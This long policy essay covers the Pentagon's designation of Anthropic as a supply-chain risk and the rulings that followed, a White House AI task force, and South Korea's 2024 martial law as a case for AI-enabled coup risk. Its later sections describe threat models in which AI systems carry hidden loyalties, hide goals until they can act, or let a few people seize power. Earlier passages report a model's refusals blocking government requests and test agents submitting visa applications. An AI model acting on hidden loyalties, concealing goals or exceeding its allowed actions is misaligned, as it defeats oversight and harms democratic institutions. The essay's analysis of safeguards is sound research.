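- A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
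- On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws. Anthropic learned of them the next day.
- On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier he had written the memorandum that justified the designations by calling Anthropic hostile.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude within days, and the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove it. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges to one of the two designations go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

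### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in San Francisco (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Were the skipped procedures harmless? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
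| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down | The court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Congress passed Section 3252 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Judge Lin held that the definition refers to covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and does not fit a company that openly insists on contract terms.

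The Pentagon's evidence of a sabotage risk was also weak. In his four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. But the company had shown with undisputed evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

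Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The other designation rests on a broader law, Section 4713. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the section covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read this to include a supplier that trains restrictions into its own model. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does,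 not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, neither the company's motives nor its inability to access a model after installation matters.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic fell outside this definition too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought the company fell within it, but that would have been a reason to side with the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

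The wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and the Associated Press notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions. The wording does not explain why they disagreed about the government's motives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Lin was also ruling on the much wider orders of February 27, which are harder to explain as a dispute over one contract.

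The courts also treated the skipped procedures differently. Both laws require certain steps before a designation, and Hegseth missed some of them. The majority considered this harmless, reasoning that a hearing beforehand would not have changed his decision. Judge Lin answered a similar argument by saying that a committed official might still change his mind if he had better information. Her approach offers stronger protection, because the majority's gives an official who has already made up his mind less reason to hear anyone out.

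On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later, former officials including Leon Panetta, who once directed the CIA, supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one too.

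For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can use it, and contractors can use it for everything else.

### The case for leaving the decision to the government

The government's argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters chose the president, the president chose the defence secretary, and both answer to Congress. Nobody voted for Amodei, and voters cannot remove him. If Anthropic can forbid two uses of its AI, another supplier could forbid the military from using its AI to defend a particular ally, perhaps because the supplier's owner has business interests in the country threatening that ally. A few executives would then be setting the rules under which the military fights.

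The Pentagon also had a practical worry, because an AI developer, unlike a missile manufacturer, can train its product to refuse a task. Judge Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, he took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Michael said that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the military it would have to call them in real time for an exception.

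Some of this evidence is disputed. One set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem with the agency. Judge Lin also found no sign that the company had sought a role in military decisions beyond its written terms. But the underlying worry does not depend on these incidents, because a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do, and a private company can change its policy.

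Under the principle that elected officials should decide, the Pentagon is clearly free to buy from someone else. Judge Lin accepted this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers. But the principle does not allow the Pentagon to punish a company for refusing, or to cut off that company's unrelated business. Congress is also part of elected government, and it wrote the procedures that Hegseth skipped.

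### How little "lawful" settles

Anthropic had a different argument for each restriction. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, a technical judgement that a developer is well placed to make. It opposed mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. Whether Americans should accept such surveillance is a political question, on which the company has no more authority than anyone else. Robert Dahl made the same distinction between technical and political questions in nuclear strategy.

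The surveillance argument is still strong, because the law has large gaps. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it had bought. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

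Agencies used to lack the staff to study everyone in these records, but AI removes much of that limit. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by a member of OpenAI's staff, cites research in which language models identified people from supposedly anonymous text on a large scale. An agency could combine many lawfully purchased records into detailed profiles of millions of Americans without clearly breaking any law.

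The rules on autonomous weapons are also loose. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or define exactly what level is appropriate. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

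In a secret programme, the government's own lawyers initially decide what counts as "lawful". Government lawyers approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records for years before an appeals court ruled it unlawful. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would have permitted that collection for nearly all the time it ran.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect, and the Pentagon was mainly defending the principle that suppliers may not impose limits beyond those in law. However, a statement of intent is not binding, and a later defence secretary could drop it without telling the public.

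Anthropic's restrictions were also a weak safeguard. They existed only in a contract, and only a law could bind every supplier and administration. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it, and it could not have switched the model off. Its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, leaving foreigners as exposed as they are under Section 702. A company can also loosen its terms to win a contract, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

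### The terms that rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Windows on Theory, the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data about Americans, and prohibits using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. OpenAI would not work with the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency for the time being, and its leaders promised to announce any change.

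On this account, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones it had just rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI's limits might bind the Pentagon less tightly. Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The Pentagon might also have minded Anthropic's public criticism more than its terms, which is roughly what Judge Lin concluded. The post comes from someone with an obvious interest in the deal, although he admits it was too early to say whether the safeguards would be enough.

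OpenAI's arrangement may give it more practical influence than Anthropic had. The contract lets the company run its own safety software and place engineers with the military. They could notice or block a forbidden use, while Anthropic could only trust the Pentagon to keep its word. If the objection to Anthropic was that a private company might interfere with an operation, that objection seems to apply to OpenAI too.

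Harris and Cho report that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so these companies presumably accepted "any lawful use", though some may have negotiated limits as OpenAI did. It is hard for one supplier to insist on limits when the Pentagon can turn to a rival that asks for fewer.

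Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It had briefed officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and it later gave some of them access. According to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA began using Mythos that month. The NSA is part of the Defence Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its systems. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, then lifted them after 18 days.

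Early access to a model like Mythos lets the government fix weaknesses before criminals or foreign states can exploit them. But the NSA also breaks into other countries' computers, so early access could temporarily give it a means of attack that others lack. The congressional intelligence committees can judge whether an agency uses this advantage properly only if they know who has the model and for what purpose.

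### What Congress has done

Congress already had a formal role in the dispute. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Congress did not ask him for more information, so its own safeguard had no effect until Anthropic sued.

Congress has also done little so far about how the military uses AI. A law from December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The reports help Congress learn about these weapons, but the law doesn't limit them.

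The annual defence authorisation bill is the most likely place for stronger rules, because Congress passes one every year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on such rules in July. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urged lawmakers to include limits that would hold the Pentagon to its legal and ethical obligations. As of December 1 the final bill was still pending, so the rules the Senate committee approved in July did not yet bind the Pentagon.

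The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a separate Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. The bill would give the government more information about its suppliers but would not make the government more transparent to the public.

The November 2026 elections may change this. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. From January Democrats will control the committees and can issue subpoenas, and several incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the government's use of technology. Passing new laws will be harder, because Trump can veto bills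 and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety rules on the most advanced models, but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The same day, he ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence". Five days later, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

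The White House had published few details about the task force, but Hindustan Times describes a charter that the press had obtained. The task force has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memorandum against it. Hegseth, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

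The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported the start of its work on October 16, so the report should be due by about mid-February 2027. It is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under its charter, the task force is also to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards.

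MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton has argued that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". His example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department's website during testing. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems and to prevent it from happening again. Clayton said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if the product acted on its own. He also wants frank discussion between companies and the government, so that officials stay informed without holding up development.

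This approach has some advantages. AI risks concern more than one agency, and a task force can start work in weeks, while a law may take years. An intelligence director knows more than most officials about foreign hackers and rival AI programmes. Clayton also used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has cited its risk management methods as a model.

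Democrats in Congress mainly object that the task force has no basis in law. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would lead to real protections. Congress did not create the task force or define its powers, so the president can change its mission or dissolve it at any time, and he could also ignore its report.

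The task force's membership is also a problem because the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon want to use the most capable AI, and their leaders now help decide what rules its developers should follow. A company that refuses to sell to the military for certain purposes may have to discuss its safety obligations with the officials it refused. Anthropic is already in that position with Michael and Hegseth. Even if neither man mentions the contract, other companies may be more reluctant to refuse the Pentagon.

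The accord gives the task force little to enforce. It is voluntary, and Trump has described it only as "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, work with independent auditors and have an independent committee supervise the staff who carry out the checks.

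On December 3, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed.

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should help ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
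- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

Dates make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised. But each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board judges its compliance. These bodies can question managers and perhaps remove them, so they are forums in Bovens's sense, but they answer to the company and its shareholders. The December milestones do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

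### The four questions in both episodes

Hegseth alone could authorise Anthropic's exclusion. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, provided it instead. The Pentagon also largely decides how the military may use AI, within loose laws. The task force can only make recommendations, so Trump keeps the final decision on anything that doesn't need a new law.

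The public learned a great deal about the dispute because Anthropic sued. The case put Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei on the public record within months, much sooner than the NSA's telephone programme became public. No lawsuit has revealed how the military used Claude or what it does with the models that replaced Claude, and the suppliers may not know either. The task force reports to the White House. Congress can summon Clayton and demand documents, but no known law requires the task force to send Congress its findings.

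The courts stopped part of what the government had done, including an order from the president. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company winning such a case against the Central Military Commission. However, six months passed between Trump's order and Judge Lin's final ruling, and Anthropic says the designation that still stands has cost it billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given in. No official is known to have faced a penalty for the measures Judge Lin found illegal, and Michael became a vice chair of the task force.

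The task force has no comparable record yet. The accord provides no legal penalty for a company that misses the December 31 or January 31 deadline. The administration could respond by asking Congress for a law or by using its power as a customer, as it did against Anthropic.

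## South Korea's martial law of 2024 and the risk of AI-enabled coups

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to stop the National Assembly from voting. The Assembly had only about two and a half hours to respond, whereas the courts had months to review the orders against Anthropic. Yoon, who had won a free election in 2022, was using the security bureaucracy against a democracy's legislature. He failed partly because some of the people he depended on hesitated to carry out his orders. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could replace those people and remove that obstacle.

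### The night of December 3

The opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, had blocked much of Yoon's programme, moved to cut his budget and brought 22 impeachment motions against officials. From at least March 2024, Yoon discussed martial law with a small group of security officials. Shin Won-sik, then the defence minister, objected. In September Yoon moved Shin to another post and gave his job to Kim Yong-hyun, who had gone to the same high school as Yoon. When opposition lawmakers asked Kim at his confirmation hearing whether he would recommend martial law, he asked them whether the military would even follow such an order.

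South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but requires the president to lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to stop his opponents from getting 151 members into the chamber.

- Shortly before the announcement, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. The law required the cabinet to deliberate, but several of those present later testified that he had simply informed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).
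- At 10:27 p.m. he declared martial law on television. A decree then banned the activities of the Assembly, local councils and political parties.
- Police sealed off the Assembly. Some members climbed over the walls, and others never got in. Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, according to the Constitutional Court ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).
- Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building. Others went to the election commission, where they took the phones of staff on duty and recorded its computer systems.
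- Kim told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, for possible arrest.
- Between 12:32 and 12:36 a.m., Yoon phoned Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defence Command, three times. He told Lee to have four soldiers carry out each lawmaker, according to OhmyNews' *낱낱이 살펴본 조성현 대령의 그날 행적... 참군인 아닌 내란가담자?*, which draws on the judgment in Yoon's trial. He told the special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside".
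- Shortly after 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

### Which soldiers and officials held back

The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. For example, an officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody had explained the purpose of the flight. Yoon told the deputy director of the intelligence service to help counterintelligence, which then asked him to find the people on its list. The deputy director later testified that he did not act on the request.

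Park You-soo, an Assembly security officer, grabbed two soldiers as they burst out of an office, and all three fell to the floor. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026), he recalls that the soldiers were highly trained and could easily have overpowered the staff, but were clearly holding back. This is one man's impression two years later, but it would help explain how Assembly staff delayed armed special forces. The soldiers still did not change sides. After the vote, they said they had to wait for orders because nobody on their side had confirmed the result.

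Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a security group under Lee Jin-woo, is the most famous of the officers who held back, and the most disputed. He became a national hero for telling a unit not to cross the Seogang Bridge on its way to the Assembly. In March 2026 Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, called him a true soldier, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이 대통령 “조성현 대령, 특진 사양해 장군 진급 못 시켜···참군인, 기억해 주길”*. The timeline that OhmyNews took from the judgment is less flattering:

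| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before midnight | Cho passes on the order to go to the Assembly and sets out himself |
| 12:42 a.m. | Lee Jin-woo tells him to enter the building and pull out lawmakers |
| 12:43 | Cho objects that his troops cannot do this and suggests that Lee talk to the special forces' commander |
| 12:56 | Lee gives him a smaller task, to help from outside while the special forces bring lawmakers out, and Cho passes it on |
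| 1:03 | The Assembly votes |
| 1:04 | Cho tells a unit of 51 soldiers at the bridge to come to the Assembly, and explains that they have to drag out everyone inside |
| 1:20 | He tells the unit to stay away, because soldiers and citizens might get hurt |

Cho gave his famous order 17 minutes after the vote, so it cannot have protected the vote. His earlier objection may have done more to protect it, since Lee took 13 minutes to respond with a smaller task and the Assembly voted seven minutes after that.

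The defence ministry gave Cho a medal in September 2025, and one special counsel (an independent prosecutor) decided not to charge him because he had responded reluctantly and finally refused. But on August 19, 2026, a second special counsel indicted him for taking part in the insurrection, according to Segye Ilbo's *“서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의*. Cho says he thought the deployment was a surprise counter-terrorism exercise, and that he kept the unit at the bridge to avoid carrying out the mission.

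*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, credits various South Korean commanders with refusing orders that night. More accurately, the main commanders obeyed the order to deploy, and some of them then stalled when Yoon told them to remove lawmakers.

Other checks depended on people taking action. Lawmakers climbed walls, staff blocked corridors and crowds gathered outside. But these people were unarmed, so they could succeed only as long as the soldiers were unwilling to hurt them. If the soldiers had been willing, the Assembly would still have had the constitutional right to end martial law, but the 151 members needed to vote for ending it might not have been in the chamber.

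### Removal and trials

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7 because most of his party boycotted the vote. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, and on April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office.

Yoon's arrest also depended on whether armed officials would obey him. On January 3, 2025, the Presidential Security Service blocked investigators with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. On January 15, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators took him into custody.

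Yoon has since received three main sentences:

- Life in prison for leading an insurrection. An appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors again want the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon says he only meant to warn the opposition.
- Seven years for bypassing his cabinet, resisting arrest and related offences. The Supreme Court made this sentence final in July 2026.
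- 23 years for sending drones into North Korea in 2024. An appeals court reduced this from 30 years on December 4, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). It found that the aim was to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to balloons that North Korea had sent over the border with rubbish.

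His subordinates received long sentences too. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports sentences of 30 years for Kim Yong-hyun and 15 for the prime minister, Han Duck-soo. In September 2026 a court sentenced five military commanders to between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, got 25 years, which an appeals court cut to nine. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports that the appeals court still considered two of his instructions a key part of the insurrection, one to call in the official responsible for travel bans and the other to have the prison service check how much room it had.

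Few of the other failures of control examined so far, from the Soviet coup of 1991 to the CIA's secret prisons, led to punishment this severe. South Korea's verdicts should make officials more careful about obeying the next such order. But an officer who has already sent troops may also conclude from the verdicts that he has little to gain from stopping. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces' commander, told lawmakers a week after the declaration that he had called a halt rather than force his way into the chamber, and he was still sentenced to nine years.

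### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a few people that relies on AI to replace the human cooperation it would otherwise need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained the danger in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. These people can refuse, stall or go on strike, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers in three ways:

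- Loyal AI staff. A leader could replace the people in an institution with AI systems that obey only him. This need not begin as a plot. An army that feared a rival might rush to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict.
- Hidden loyalties. An AI system could appear to serve everyone while secretly favouring one person. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk here, because today's systems may help to build their successors and could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but no such model has taken part in a real plot.
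- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would give them better strategy, persuasion and weapons research than anyone who tried to stop them. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

All three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to put it in important positions. Forethought says that people disagree widely about when AI will surpass human experts, but considers five to ten years plausible.

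The argument holds even if AI stays under human control, since a reliably obedient system would suit a coup plotter best. Even if Veitch is right that AI agents would prove disloyal to dictators, a plotter who wrongly trusted his systems could still overthrow a government before he discovered his mistake.

Yoon had the legal authority to command the troops, and they went where he sent them, but he lacked people willing to drag lawmakers out of the chamber by force. AI-controlled machines that put his orders first would have carried out the removal.

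AI systems designed to put the law first might have protected the Assembly better than the soldiers did. People obeyed most of Yoon's orders that night, while a well-designed system might have refused at the start. Forethought accepts that AI systems will not blindly serve a leader by default, and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. The worry is that heads of state and company executives have the motive and authority to push for systems that obey them instead.

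Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. According to Forethought's post on government AI, a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That head start is useful for fixing security flaws and is probably far too short for a coup today, but it would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

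### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why the number of people involved matters. Suppose a coup needs twenty people to carry out their orders, each complies with probability 0.9, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them comply is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If AI does the work of eighteen of them and always obeys, only two people have to comply:

0.9² = 0.81

The chance of full compliance rises from about 12% to 81%, although neither of the two remaining people has become more willing.

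The numbers are invented, and independence is unrealistic because people in a coup watch one another and most want to end up on the winning side, as the Soviet commanders did in August 1991. Suppose that half the time everyone expects the coup to succeed and complies with probability 0.99, and half the time everyone has doubts and complies with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but all twenty people now comply about 42% of the time. Two people would both comply about 82% of the time, so replacing the other eighteen still helps the plotters, but by much less than if their decisions were independent.

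A coup can also survive some refusals. If it needed only 17 of the twenty to comply, and each independently had a 0.9 probability of complying, it would have an 87% chance of getting enough of them. Plotters therefore have a reason to give the same job to several units. In Seoul, Lee Jin-woo turned to the special forces after Cho objected. But the plotters had to act before the National Assembly voted to lift martial law, so even people who complied could defeat them by acting slowly.

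Copies of one AI model would be even less independent than frightened colonels because they have the same training. If one obeys an illegal order, the rest probably will too. For better or worse, one decision by whoever trained the model could then replace thousands of separate decisions by soldiers.

### Whether superintelligence would end democracy by default

The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further, arguing that it makes no difference who builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. According to the essay, liberal democracy depends on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. ASI would end this balance, because whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition.

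The essay gives the example of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Suppose DARPA built the first superintelligence and the head of the project decided to take power. If the president sent the army to seize the data centres, the army would lose, and DARPA could ignore an order from Congress to hand over the system. Democracy would continue only if the head of the project allowed it, and the result would probably be a global dictatorship even if the system did exactly what that person wanted.

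The first of two exceptions the essay allows is that AI might progress slowly, with control spread widely at every step and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. This is hard to arrange because the best models need enormous computers, and wide distribution would also give more people dangerous abilities.

Alternatively, the superintelligence might itself protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. Its makers would then have to design it to resist changes to that goal, so they could not correct a mistake in how they defined democracy. They would also hold great power while they trained it, unless the law let outsiders scrutinize the training.

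The main objection is that this argument assumes one actor gains a lead before anyone else responds. Readers of the essay pointed out that officials would probably notice a project approaching such power and take it over, and that there might be several superintelligences, which could keep one another in check. One reader observed that Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, did not use it to take over the country.

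The comparison with Oppenheimer is not very reassuring. He would have needed thousands of people to seize power, because a bomb cannot arrest opponents or run a ministry. A superintelligence might do that work itself. Government intervention also only partly answers the claim. It could stop a rogue project leader, but the president or an agency would then control the system, and President Yoon himself declared martial law. The possibility of several rival systems is a better objection, because no one would then have an uncontested lead. How much it helps depends on how long a rival would need to catch up, which nobody knows.

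The essay makes a good case that a large, sudden lead would be extremely dangerous in anyone's hands. It does less to show that such a lead is likely, and "by strong default" seems too confident.

### The case against developing AGI in secret

Other people can respond to a leading AI project only if they know about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company might reach AGI and use it internally while telling only a few people, perhaps including some in the White House. He had two main objections:

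- It would be less safe. A small group would have to work out whether the system was under control, and the many scientists outside the project could not check its reasoning.
- It would concentrate power. The same few people would decide what goals to give the AI and whose orders it followed, and legislators, courts and the public would not know that there was a decision to make.

The usual argument for secrecy is that openness helps rivals catch up and makes everyone hurry. Kokotajlo used to find this convincing but changed his mind. A developer can also be partly open, revealing what a system can do and what rules it follows without publishing the system itself. Even that would show rivals what is possible, which might encourage them to spend more.

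The NSA kept its collection of telephone records secret for years. Yoon, by contrast, had to announce martial law on television because he needed the country to obey it, and lawmakers were on their way to the Assembly within minutes. A small group with secret control of very capable AI might not have to announce anything until it was too late to resist.

### Safeguards for governments that use AI

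The two Forethought publications propose safeguards that would provide some of the restraint that reluctant people provided in Seoul. They acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove some safeguards on the way to taking power, and that rules could slow a democracy's adoption of AI while its foreign rivals moved ahead.

**Law-following AI.** Governments would use only AI systems trained to follow the law as well as instructions. In Seoul, such a system should have refused to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly, because the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law. The first order, to send troops to the Assembly, would have been harder to judge. The president can declare martial law, and a system that believed it was on a counter-terrorism exercise, as Cho says he did, might have obeyed. It would also have needed a trustworthy way to learn that the Assembly had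 voted to end martial law.

The drawback is that the system may refuse a lawful order in an emergency. The Pentagon objected to much narrower limits in Anthropic's contract. Someone must also decide which laws the system follows and how it interprets them, and a leader who controlled that decision could use the safeguard to his own advantage. Forethought suggests a narrower minimum, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to assess.

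AI companies often can't check how a government uses their models, because contracts forbid them to keep the data. Forethought therefore wants the government to log its own use of AI and let oversight bodies examine the logs. Such logs would have made little difference on the night of December 3, when the whole country could see what was happening.

Copies of military records held by another branch of government might have helped before martial law was declared, if a committee of the National Assembly had been able to see who ordered the drone flights into North Korea. They would also have helped afterwards. The charges against Yoon included telling a commander to delete records from secure military phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*. Such an order could not have erased copies held outside the executive. But foreign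 spies would have good reason to target those copies, and overseers would probably need AI of their own to search them.

If a military buys AI from several independent suppliers and one company's model has a hidden loyalty, the other companies' models probably won't share it. This safeguard would have done little in Seoul, where Yoon's plan relied on several separate military commands and the police. They all answered to him, and their leaders all sent people. Using several suppliers protects against a corrupt supplier much better than against a head of state who can give orders to every system. It also costs more, makes the systems harder to connect, and gives more companies access to military secrets.

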